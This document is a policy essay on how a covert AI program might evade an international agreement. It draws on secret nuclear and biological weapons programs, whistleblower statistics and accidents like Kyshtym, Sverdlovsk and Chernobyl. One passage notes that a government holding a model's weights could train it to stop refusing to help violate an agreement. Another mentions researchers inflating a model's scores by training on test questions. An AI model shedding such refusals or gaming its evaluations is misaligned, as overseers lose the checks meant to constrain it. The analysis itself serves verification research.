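Security officers usually respond with compartmentalization, dividing the work so that nobody knows more than necessary. This also keeps colleagues from learning from one another. Suppose teams unknowingly repeat each other's failures, and this wastes a fifth of all experiments. If research depends on compute as strongly as today's researchers estimate, research would slow by about 9%. That figure counts only the wasted computing, and a team that never hears about a useful result could lose much more.

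Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, shows how isolating researchers to keep secrets can hinder their work. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes separated working groups, government housing and monitored communication. But the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on regular meetings where scientists from different groups could discuss their work.

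The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* that the young soldiers running the calculating machines didn't know what their numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three. Part of the gain came from improvements in the group's procedures, but Feynman thought knowing the purpose had also changed how the soldiers worked. They began inventing better methods themselves and no longer needed supervision at night.

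### Isolation by a state, persuasion by a company

The Soviet Union kept many of its nuclear weapons workers in closed cities, fenced towns that didn't appear on public maps and that outsiders needed permission to enter. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown describes how people in one of them, Ozersk, accepted tight control over their lives in return for better housing, wages and shops than most Soviet citizens had. Leaving meant losing these privileges as well as breaking the rules.

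The arrangement worked only while the state could pay for it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep those scientists in peaceful jobs.

A government could isolate a few hundred AI researchers much more easily than a whole city, especially if it were willing to use force. It could instead let them live at home and pretend to have other jobs. That would avoid building a conspicuous new town but leave them in daily contact with friends and relatives. Democracies can isolate people too, as Los Alamos showed, but the United States did it during a world war, when most of the scientists wanted to be there.

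A company has to rely on money, loyalty and contracts. It can threaten to sue, but it can't stop an employee from resigning, moving abroad or calling a regulator. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known disclosures from companies and governments between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it.

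When the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years, which would be too short for a program that needed ten. But Beri and Baker could study only cases that had been exposed, and two of those had lasted 26 and 38 years. Wrongdoing that nobody reported may typically last much longer than three years.

### Three insiders who talked

In 1973, a year after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union began setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that hid work on these weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain during a work trip to France in 1989. Western governments already suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating. Pasechnik revealed that the program was far larger than they had thought and included work on plague that antibiotics couldn't treat.

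Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, about 19 years after the organization's founding. He described preparations to produce anthrax and smallpox on an industrial scale. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), Alibek writes that he had believed the Americans were running a secret program too. He changed his mind in December 1991, after visiting American sites during an exchange of inspections.

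An AI agreement could have the same effect on people in a covert program. A government might tell its researchers that the other side is certainly cheating, but they would be less likely to believe this if they saw convincing evidence that the other side was complying.

In 1986, almost 30 years after construction began at Dimona, Israel's nuclear center, the *Sunday Times* published an account by Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked there as a technician. Outsiders had known about the site since 1960, and many assumed that Israel had nuclear weapons. Vanunu's photographs showed an underground plant for separating plutonium. Experts who studied his evidence concluded that Israel could have built 100 to 200 warheads, many more than earlier estimates suggested.

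All three disclosures turned a suspicion into detailed evidence. That would be valuable in AI, where a satellite may find a building full of chips but can't see what they are training. But the disclosures came after 16 to almost 30 years. If a hidden AI program needed ten years, waiting for someone like Pasechnik would take too long.

### Why headcount matters

If each person has a 0.1% chance of disclosing the program in any year, independently of everyone else, the chance that at least one of *n* people discloses it that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 10% for 100 people and 63% for 1,000.

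The Soviet and Israeli programs kept their secrets much better than this. Biopreparat eventually had about 30,000 employees, by Alibek's account. If it averaged half that number over 16 years, its staff worked about 240,000 person-years before Pasechnik defected. Dimona had about 2,700 employees in 1986, and the same method gives about 38,000 person-years before Vanunu. The table applies these rates to a smaller program.

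| Basis | Yearly chance per person | 1,000 people, one year | 1,000 people, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Dimona | 0.0026% | 2.6% | 23% |
| Biopreparat | 0.0004% | 0.4% | 4% |

Each historical rate rests on a single disclosure and ignores any informants that intelligence agencies kept secret. The calculation also counts people who had little to reveal. Only about 150 of Dimona's employees could enter the underground plant. If that number stayed the same for 20 years, the people who knew the most made one disclosure in 3,000 person-years. At that rate, a group of 1,000 well-informed people would have a 28% chance of at least one disclosure in a year. Reducing the number of people who understand the program therefore protects the secret more than reducing the total staff.

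The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because colleagues react to the same events. A frightening accident or a change of government could make many of them want to talk at once. In an extreme case, everyone stays silent in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year each person has a 10% chance of talking. Each person's average chance of talking is still 0.1% a year, but the chance that anyone talks in a given year is only about 1%, whether the program has 100 people or 1,000.

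A secret AI program may be most likely to leak just as it succeeds. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that the risk of leaks rises with the importance of the development as well as with the number of people who know about it. Researchers who kept quiet about a mediocre model might speak out if a later one frightened them.

### AI systems in place of staff

AI companies were moving toward automated research in 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published that June, says that humans were still important to AI research but that the balance would probably shift substantially toward automation within several years.

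In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, which write and test software, was doubling roughly every month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI.

Rising spending on agents shows that researchers use them more, but it doesn't show that a company could manage without researchers. OpenAI's hiring plan in March included more researchers. A company may also keep extra people to go faster, so we can't tell from its payroll how small a team could do the work. A hidden program might accept slower progress to keep its team small.

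Even if the research were fully automated, other people could still reveal the program. If a program has 500 researchers and 1,000 site workers, and each person again has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it in a given year, the yearly risk of disclosure is 78%. Cutting the researchers to 50 lowers the risk only to 65%, unless the site workers know too little to expose the program. Automated researchers also use chips that the program could otherwise use for experiments.

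*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers training AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an agreement. A secret program could then rely less on these systems to replace human staff. But a government with a model's weights could probably train the model to stop refusing, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this.

### Watching experts and protecting informants

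Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted topics. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, with someone from the researchers' own government present, and monitor where they work. If several specialists left their jobs at once and couldn't say what they were doing, inspectors would have reason to investigate.

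Looking for covert researchers would mean watching many innocent people. Suppose officials use a lie detector to screen 50,000 researchers, 500 of whom work for a covert program. If the test catches 80% of the covert researchers and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will flag 400 covert researchers and 4,950 innocent ones. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. A flag could justify further questions, but it would be poor grounds for taking away someone's job or passport.

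Whistleblower programs intrude on far fewer people, but they have to offer effective protection. In the cases Beri and Baker studied, 57% to 67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation and 13% received death threats. Beri and Baker recommend legal protection, anonymous reporting and a share of any fine, perhaps the 10% to 30% that American financial regulators already pay. Scher and colleagues worry that rewards under a treaty could look like paying citizens to betray their country.

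Their draft would forbid retaliation, cancel any contract that prevents people from reporting violations and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. American law has precedents for asylum. A 1949 act let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 act provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

Asylum works only for people who can get out and stay safe. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. A state that expected defections could confiscate passports or keep researchers' families at home. Inspectors might want limits on experts' travel to make monitoring easier, but such limits would give a cheating government an excuse to keep its researchers from leaving.

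## How secret weapons programs compared with open ones

Nobody has uncovered a secret AI program that broke an international agreement, so there is no direct record of how much hiding slows one down. But several governments have hidden nuclear or biological weapons programs, and inspectors, defectors and historians have since worked out what many of those programs achieved. There are hardly any open weapons programs to compare them with, because every government that builds such weapons keeps secrets about them.

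### Whom a program hides from

A government that hides weapons work only from its own public and its enemies has to pay for guards and background checks, and its teams learn less from one another. But it can still buy whatever equipment it needs and build at full scale. Hiding from inspectors and suppliers is much more restrictive, because the program can't order equipment that would raise questions or construct a building it can't explain. A covert AI program would face these restrictions, so the most useful precedents are weapons programs that faced them too.

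The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, imposed the costs of concealment on many governments. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) counts seven countries that started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that have started since then, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years on average.

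The figures can't show that hiding caused the extra ten years. The three later successes were Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, and with only three projects, one slow one can change the average a lot. Of the three, only North Korea had joined the treaty. Hymans also argues that most of the later countries had weaker institutions than the earlier ones, which could explain the delay even if inspectors played no part.

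### The Manhattan Project

The United States built the first atomic bombs quickly and in secret. The Army took over the work in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them didn't know the project's purpose, nor did most of the members of Congress who funded it.

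Secrecy did little to limit the size of the Manhattan Project. The Army built whole towns for it and tried several ways of making bomb material at the same time. When copper ran short, it borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to make magnet coils. The project is therefore a good precedent for a secret national AI project in a world with no agreement, where the government could take as many chips as it wanted, but a poor one for a program that has to hide its chips from inspectors.

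One part of the project can be compared directly with Iraq's later covert program, because both used electromagnetic isotope separation to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that bombs need. Enrichment raises that share, usually to about 90% for a weapon. In electromagnetic separation, a machine fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply, so they land in a different collector from the heavier atoms.

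The American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, broke ground in February 1943. It eventually had more than 20,000 workers and about 1,150 machines for enriching uranium. Within two and a half years it had supplied the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

### Iraq goes underground

Iraq joined the NPT early and at first tried to get bomb material from a reactor that inspectors could visit. France sold Iraq the reactor, known as Osirak, in the 1970s. Israel bombed it in June 1981, before it started operating.

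In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that Iraq's Osiraq reactor would have led to a bomb. French technicians were always there, and IAEA inspectors came every few weeks. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would also have needed more fuel than normal research did, and France could have stopped supplying it.

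After the strike, Saddam Hussein freed the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT by arguing that leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions. Inspectors kept checking that Osirak was in ruins while the new program grew elsewhere. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack started a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also forced it onto a harder, slower technical route. Reiter thinks Iraq had weapons plans before the strike but agrees that Saddam became more committed afterward.

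The size of Iraq's nuclear program is uncertain. Reiter reports that it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The 7,000 probably includes technicians, since the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. David Albright, who took part in the inspections, thinks the key people numbered only a few hundred (*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, 1997). Hymans puts the cost at $1 billion over ten years, and Albright puts it at more than $1 billion for enrichment alone. Nobody has reconciled these figures with Reiter's $10 billion.

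### Choosing a method that nobody controlled

In 1981 Iraqi scientists compared ways of enriching uranium and chose electromagnetic separation. They knew it was expensive, needed a lot of labor and wasted uranium. But export-control lists didn't include the main equipment, so Iraq could buy parts without attracting much attention.

Hiding was only one of Iraq's reasons for the choice. The United States had published much of the technology after the Second World War, and Iraq could build the first machines itself. The equipment was large and had few moving parts, which suited inexperienced engineers. If one machine broke, the others could keep working. Iraqi planners thought gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, were too difficult. An open program with the same engineers might therefore have made the same choice.

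The machines performed badly. Iraq planned to install 70 large separators and 20 smaller ones at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and to produce 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. It had scheduled 24 of the large machines to be in place by December 1990 but had installed only eight.

In their best month, those eight machines produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4%. They were designed to produce about 640 grams a month enriched to 18%. The 150 grams contained about 6 grams of uranium-235, roughly 5% of the planned amount. At that rate, the machines would have needed more than 190 years to collect enough uranium-235 for one 15-kilogram batch of weapon-grade material.

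From 1988 until American and allied aircraft bombed the sites in January 1991, the separators at Al Tarmiya and at Iraq's main research center made about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, of which only about 7 grams was enriched above 20%. Oak Ridge had used the same basic method to make material for a bomb in a quarter of the time, but it had over a hundred times as many machines and the support of the best American industrial companies. The comparison therefore shows how much scale and skill matter, and hiding accounts for some unknown part of the difference.

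### Where hiding cost Iraq time

Some costs are easier to blame on concealment. Iraq started building a copy of Al Tarmiya at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers from Baghdad, so that one plant might survive if an enemy found and destroyed the other. To keep the second site secret, it used only Iraqi builders. The copy was 80% to 90% complete when the bombing started, but it contained no separators. Iraq couldn't train enough people for two sites at once, and even Al Tarmiya was short of trained staff.

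Saddam had also forbidden the program to seek sensitive help abroad. According to Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, broke this rule after taking charge of part of the program in 1987. The results are the best evidence of how much the rule had hindered the program.

In 1981 Iraq's scientists considered centrifuges too hard to attempt. The first ones Iraq built used an American design from the open literature, and after two years of work they still couldn't spin fast enough to separate uranium. In August 1988 a German specialist brought Iraq secret drawings of a better design, and later supplied about 70 classified reports. Another provided about 90 more reports and some 40 finished rotors, the tubes that spin inside the machine. By the middle of 1990 Iraq was testing one of the new centrifuges with uranium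 gas.

The help also made the program easier to notice. In 1989 a German company trained about 20 Iraqis in related techniques, but it canceled the next year's courses as the German government grew suspicious. Hymans writes that Kamel's purchases were so blatant that they had begun attracting foreign attention by the end of the decade. Iraq ordered factory equipment before it had a working centrifuge, knowing that design changes would make some of it useless. By buying early, it got many key items before governments tightened their controls. A program free to buy at any time could have waited until the design was settled.

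How close Iraq came to a bomb is still in dispute. Albright thinks electromagnetic separation would have yielded a first batch of bomb material in 1992 at the earliest, and probably a year or two later. Iraq planned to have a 1,000-centrifuge plant in 1994. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also tried to make a bomb within six months from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection, but it was several months behind when the bombing began.

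Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, judges that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans disagrees, arguing that the program's staff were exhausted, cynical and divided by 1991.

If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq's covert program would have taken 13 or 14 years, about twice the average for projects that started before 1970. Some of the difference came from Iraq's weaker industry and management rather than from hiding. But Reiter's account of Osirak implies that Iraq might never have got a bomb while inspectors could watch its reactor. Working in secret was slower than working freely would have been, but faster than trying to cheat in front of the inspectors.

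### Success in South Africa and failure in Libya

South Africa announced in 1970 that it had invented a new way to enrich uranium. It hadn't joined the NPT, so it could run its pilot plant without inspections, and it needed to hide only what the uranium was for. It completed its first nuclear device in 1979 and had six by the time it ended the program in 1989.

South Africa's nuclear weapons program chose a simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another, as the Hiroshima bomb did. Its engineers were confident the design would work without a test, so the program could continue after a Soviet satellite spotted its test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977 and foreign pressure made South Africa abandon the site. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in 1993 and put its cost at less than 800 million rand, or a few hundred million dollars. Only a few hundred people worked on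 the weapons at any one time.

Libya had far more outside help but still failed. It bought designs and centrifuge equipment from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to several governments. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up the program in 2003, IAEA inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Braut-Hegghammer writes that the staff left some of it unopened because they feared Libya's unstable electricity supply would damage it. Other machines had broken, and nobody knew how to repair them. Libyan scientists had already spent the 1980s trying and failing to build centrifuges.

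Libya's weapons program had so few scientists that it couldn't fire those who didn't come to work. Some stayed away because of the commute, and others had taken second jobs because the pay was low. The program also depended on Egyptians, some of whom went on strike when Libya and Egypt fought in 1977.

The Soviet biological program, which Biopreparat ran under civilian cover, was much larger than any of these covert nuclear programs. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so Biopreparat mainly had to deceive foreign intelligence services and many of its own scientists. It built plants that could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime. But it provides little evidence about how fast a secret program can advance, because the Soviet military had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s.

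| Program | Duration | Staff | Cost | Hidden from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 3 years | 130,000 at its peak | $2 billion at the time | The public and enemies | Three bombs by August 1945 |
| Iraq after 1981 | Almost 10 years, until the Gulf War | About 7,000 | $1 billion to $10 billion | Inspectors, suppliers and foreign governments | No bomb |
| South Africa | Early 1970s to 1989, with a first device in 1979 | A few hundred at a time | Under 800 million rand | The public and foreign governments | Six bombs |
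| Libya | About 30 years | Too few trained people | Unknown, but large | Inspectors and foreign governments | No bomb |
| Soviet biological program after 1972 | About 20 years | 30,000 in Biopreparat | No reliable total | Treaty partners and many of its own staff | Weapons on an industrial scale |

Neither staff nor spending predicts a program's results very well. South Africa succeeded with a small fraction of Iraq's workforce. It had a better industrial base and a simpler plan, and being able to run its most conspicuous plant in the open may have helped just as much.

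### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* gives a reason why secrecy might slow even a well-funded program. The book draws on archives and interviews with scientists from the American and Soviet programs, and argues that making biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, with results that rarely match the investment.

Much of the difficulty comes from the need for tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and can't fully write down. Bacteria and viruses react to small changes in handling, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may fail in another until someone who has done it before comes to help. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, received an anthrax strain and written procedures from older military laboratories, but still needed specialists from those laboratories and several years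 of adjustments before it could produce the weapon reliably.

People in a program share this kind of knowledge by moving around, watching one another and talking about their failures, which security officers try to prevent. *Barriers to Bioweapons* therefore concludes that hiding a program requires a form of organization that conflicts with the one needed to produce knowledge.

The argument convincingly explains how concealment slows a program, but not by how many years. The American program was legal and never had to hide from inspectors, yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, uses both it and the Soviet program as evidence that gathering information and experts doesn't guarantee success. Some of the trouble must therefore come from the biology or from ordinary management. The effect of concealment is probably also smaller in nuclear programs, since uranium behaves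 far more predictably than bacteria. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview by Hear This Idea, covers difficulties that biological programs face and nuclear ones don't.

### Was it only bad management?

Hymans thinks most slow nuclear programs are slow because they are badly managed. Scientists work well when managers respect their judgment and protect them from politics. Where the state is weak, leaders try to speed up the work with threats and rewards, and the staff respond by hiding problems, blaming one another and avoiding decisions.

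Hymans's best example is Kamel. In 1987 Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge team, how long it would take to get a first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and promised to do it in one year. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test. Kamel also made scientists compete by repeating each other's work, and ordered sudden changes of method that made earlier work useless.

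China, by contrast, was poor and had just suffered a famine, yet it built a bomb in about half a decade. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), in a review of Hymans's book, attributes this to Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organizer who had the freedom to run the project well. In Yugoslavia, Tito ordered the generals to produce a nuclear explosive after India tested one in 1974, but they never did. Libya and Iraq were rich in oil and also failed, so money can't be the main explanation.

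Hymans argues that the need to hide was not the main reason nuclear projects slowed down. Projects had already been getting slower for at least 20 years before the 1990s, when export controls became strict and IAEA inspectors began searching hard for hidden sites.

This is a good argument, but it goes a little too far. Iraq took export-control lists into account when it chose its method in 1981, so even weak controls were already steering programs toward inefficient technology. The NPT may also have changed which countries tried to build bombs. Several with strong institutions, such as Sweden and West Germany, could have built them but joined the treaty instead. If capable governments drop out, the remaining projects will be worse managed on average, and that is partly due to the treaty.

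The timing in Iraq doesn't fit Hymans's account very well either. Albright's records show that Kamel took over the centrifuge group in August 1987 but had no authority over Jafar's separators until 1988, when they were already badly behind. Progress was faster on the centrifuges, which Kamel controlled for longest, than on any other method in the program. Kamel's bullying surely did damage, but the foreign experts he brought in seem to have more than made up for it.

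Braut-Hegghammer also blames weak institutions, but in her account the problem was that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi controlled the scientists closely enough to know how the work was going. In 1985 Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody wanted to tell him. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed an agency that Kamel ran, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge.

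In 1989, Iraq produced all of its uranium enriched above 20%, using a small machine that could make only tiny amounts of it. Khidhir Hamza, who had worked in the program, said this was a trick to quiet critics of Jafar's separators. Other former insiders have called Hamza an unreliable witness, but Albright found that Iraq's production records were consistent with the story.

Secrecy makes this sort of deception easier because no outside expert can check what the scientists tell their leaders, but the Manhattan Project and South Africa's program show that it doesn't make deception inevitable. These cases don't show how much of the delay each cause produced, but the pattern is fairly clear. Whether a hidden program succeeded at all depended largely on having competent institutions, and hiding added years to the programs that could succeed.

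### Which lessons apply to AI

Hymans's explanation suggests that hidden AI programs are unlikely to fail through incompetence, because the countries with the most chips and researchers to hide, the United States and China, have both run large secret technical projects successfully. Hymans points out that even Stalin's police state left its physicists enough autonomy to build a bomb. An AI agreement should therefore assume that a cheating government will manage its program well.

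A hidden AI program would probably face the same problem with foreign help that Iraq did. Consulting outside experts and buying better equipment would speed its work, but each contact would give investigators another chance to find it. The program would also have to choose its methods partly by what it could do unnoticed. It might therefore train across many small sites even though this wastes computing power, much as Iraq used separators that wasted uranium and labor.

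The comparison is weakest for chips. Iraq could build most of a separator itself from magnets, pumps and steel, so given enough time it could have made as many as it needed. A hidden AI program can't make advanced chips in a workshop. This is a reason to expect secrecy to lengthen an AI program's timeline by more than the rough doubling in Iraq, at least if the program starts with few chips and can't get more.

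A copied AI model is already complete, unlike the crates of parts that Libya couldn't turn into working centrifuges. A government with suitable chips and a few competent engineers could have the model running within days, and it would perform exactly as well as the original. Biological weapons are harder to copy because a strain can behave differently in a new laboratory. Tacit knowledge would matter more once the program tried to improve the model, since its researchers would have to decide which experiments to run with limited computing power and work out why a training run was failing.

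Leaders could also check an AI program's progress more easily than Saddam could check Jafar's. They could give the model new problems and see how many it solved, without waiting years for a plant to open. Researchers might still cheat by training the model on the test questions, but a leader with a little technical advice could catch that by testing it on new ones.

Methods change much faster in AI than in uranium enrichment. Iraq could spend a decade on 1940s technology because its uranium would have made a bomb just as destructive as uranium from a modern plant. A hidden AI program that kept the same methods for ten years would probably waste most of its computing power. But if it could read published research, it would keep getting better methods for free, while Iraq had to obtain secret drawings from individual Germans.

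Iraq was also trying to repeat what other countries had done decades earlier, so its scientists knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to make one. A covert AI program trying to build a system beyond anyone else's would have no such guide. Of these weapons programs, only the Manhattan Project had to work without one, and it had almost unlimited resources, which a covert AI program wouldn't have.

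Outsiders seriously misjudged Iraq's nuclear program twice. Before 1991 they missed most of it, even though it had thousands of staff, a Yugoslav company had built its main plant, and IAEA inspectors were visiting the country. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much greater powers found and dismantled the program. American analysts later wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted it, a mistake that helped to start the 2003 war. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapons design since 1991. Governments looking for hidden AI chips could also miss a real program or wrongly conclude that one exists.

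## Secrecy, accidents and safety practice

Hiding slowed weapons programs, and it may also have made them more dangerous to the people who worked in them or lived nearby. Managers may not tell workers what they are handling or warn other sites after an accident, and outsiders can't check the designs. Leaders who fear discovery have a reason to hurry. When something goes wrong, they may not call for help, because the doctors and firefighters would learn what the program was doing.

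Four well-known cases from the nuclear and biological programs test most of these ideas. They can show how secrecy does harm, but not how often. Hidden programs also conceal their accidents, so nobody has a fair count of accidents in hidden and open programs.

### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

Most workers at the wartime enrichment plants in Oak Ridge didn't know they were making material for a bomb. If too much uranium-235 collects in one place, it starts a chain reaction. In a factory, the burst of radiation could kill anyone nearby, though the reaction wouldn't destroy a city.

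The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought they would never have that much in one place. Nobody had told them that a chain reaction needs far less uranium in water. Water slows neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily. A bare metal sphere needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a reaction, but in water less than one kilogram can be enough.

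In *Los Alamos from Below*, Feynman recalled that the physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the problem on a visit from Los Alamos. Segrè saw workers moving containers of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the enriched uranium the same way. Los Alamos calculated safe amounts and sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found large stocks on both sides of the same wall, which an earlier visitor had missed. Feynman argued that the staff couldn't follow safety rules they didn't understand. The officer in charge agreed to tell them the reason for the rules, and engineers redesigned the plant before anyone was hurt.

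Feynman told this story 30 years later, and told it well, so he may have embellished some details. It is still the clearest of the four cases, because secrecy created the danger and relaxing the secrecy removed it.

Knowing about the hazard didn't prevent every accident. In 1958, uranium solution at Oak Ridge ran into a drum and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers, all of whom survived. Workers can also be unaware of a hazard that isn't secret. In 1999, employees of a licensed fuel company in Tokaimura, Japan, used buckets to pour too much uranium solution into a tank. They had little training in the danger, and two of them died.

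### The explosion near Kyshtym

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the plutonium plant where many people in the closed city of Ozersk worked. Because Ozersk was secret, the accident was named after the nearby town of Kyshtym.

The waste produced heat and needed constant cooling. The cooling failed, and so did the instruments meant to warn the staff. The liquid evaporated, and the dry salts left behind exploded with the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. Most of the radioactive material fell near the tank, but the wind carried some of it about 300 kilometers. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people, many of them only after months of exposure.

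There are no confirmed deaths from the blast itself. Commonly repeated estimates of later deaths range from about 200 to about 8,000. The higher figure is doubtful because the effects of the explosion are hard to separate from those of the waste Mayak had been dumping into the Techa River since 1949.

Secrecy made the aftermath worse. A regional newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights, and officials moved villagers without explaining why. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, but the Soviet government didn't confirm it until 1989. The CIA had collected reports of the accident years earlier and kept those secret too. For decades, engineers who looked after similar tanks elsewhere couldn't properly study what had gone wrong.

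Secrecy's role in causing the explosion is less clear. An independent inspector might have objected to a tank with broken instruments, but we don't know that Mayak's managers would have listened. They were also in a hurry because of the arms race with the United States, not because they wanted to finish before inspectors arrived. Of all the ways secrecy might cause accidents, rushing to avoid discovery has the least historical support. None of the four cases shows an accident caused by fear of discovery, and the closest precedent is Iraq's rush to build a bomb after it invaded Kuwait.

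A more open program had a serious accident less than two weeks after Kyshtym. A reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for Britain's bombs caught fire and released radioactive iodine. The public knew the site existed, and within days the government stopped the sale of milk from surrounding farms. Later studies estimated that the release caused between 100 and 240 cancers. But the prime minister held back the full report, and American secrecy law had cut British engineers off from much of what Americans had learned about such reactors.

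### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. Alibek, who wasn't there, later heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and that a supervisor had forgotten to record this in the logbook. The next shift turned on the machines without a filter.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. Nearly all the patients had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. The Soviet government reported 64 deaths, and Alibek gives 105. The security police confiscated hospital records, so an exact count may no longer be possible.

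A forgotten logbook entry could cause an accident in any factory, including a legal one. In 2019, a legal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and bacteria in its exhaust infected more than 10,000 people, none of whom are known to have died.

In Sverdlovsk, though, secrecy probably cost lives after the release. Inhaled anthrax often takes more than a week to cause symptoms, and antibiotics can prevent the illness if people take them early. An immediate warning would have let doctors start treating people downwind before most of them fell ill. Local doctors got no warning and at first suspected pneumonia. A pathologist recognized anthrax on April 10, eight days after the release. The authorities then handed out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but they blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility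 in 1992.

### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

The Chernobyl power station operated openly and supplied electricity to the public grid, but Soviet officials had treated an earlier accident at a reactor of the same type as a secret.

The type was called the RBMK, and it had two flaws that made each other worse. When the cooling water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up, which made more steam. The control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons, had graphite sections on their lower ends. If operators had pulled the rods all the way out and then dropped them back in to shut the reactor down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which could increase the power there for a few seconds.

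*The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reports that operators disconnected the wrong turbine on November 30, 1975. The reactor shut down automatically. After the operators restarted it, part of the core overheated and radioactive material escaped. The accident rates 3 on the seven-level international scale, while Chernobyl rates 7.

The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. But a later Soviet inquiry, reprinted in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), shows that a government commission understood the design was at fault. In 1976 the commission discussed the need for a faster emergency shutdown. The people in charge of other RBMK plants never learned the real causes.

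Chernobyl's operators did get a new rule, according to one operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International. They had to shut the reactor down if the number of control rods in the core fell below the equivalent of 15. The staff thought the rule was meant to help them spread the power evenly. Nobody had explained that with too few rods in the core, the emergency shutdown itself could become dangerous. On the night of the disaster, April 26, 1986, the reactor had the equivalent of about eight.

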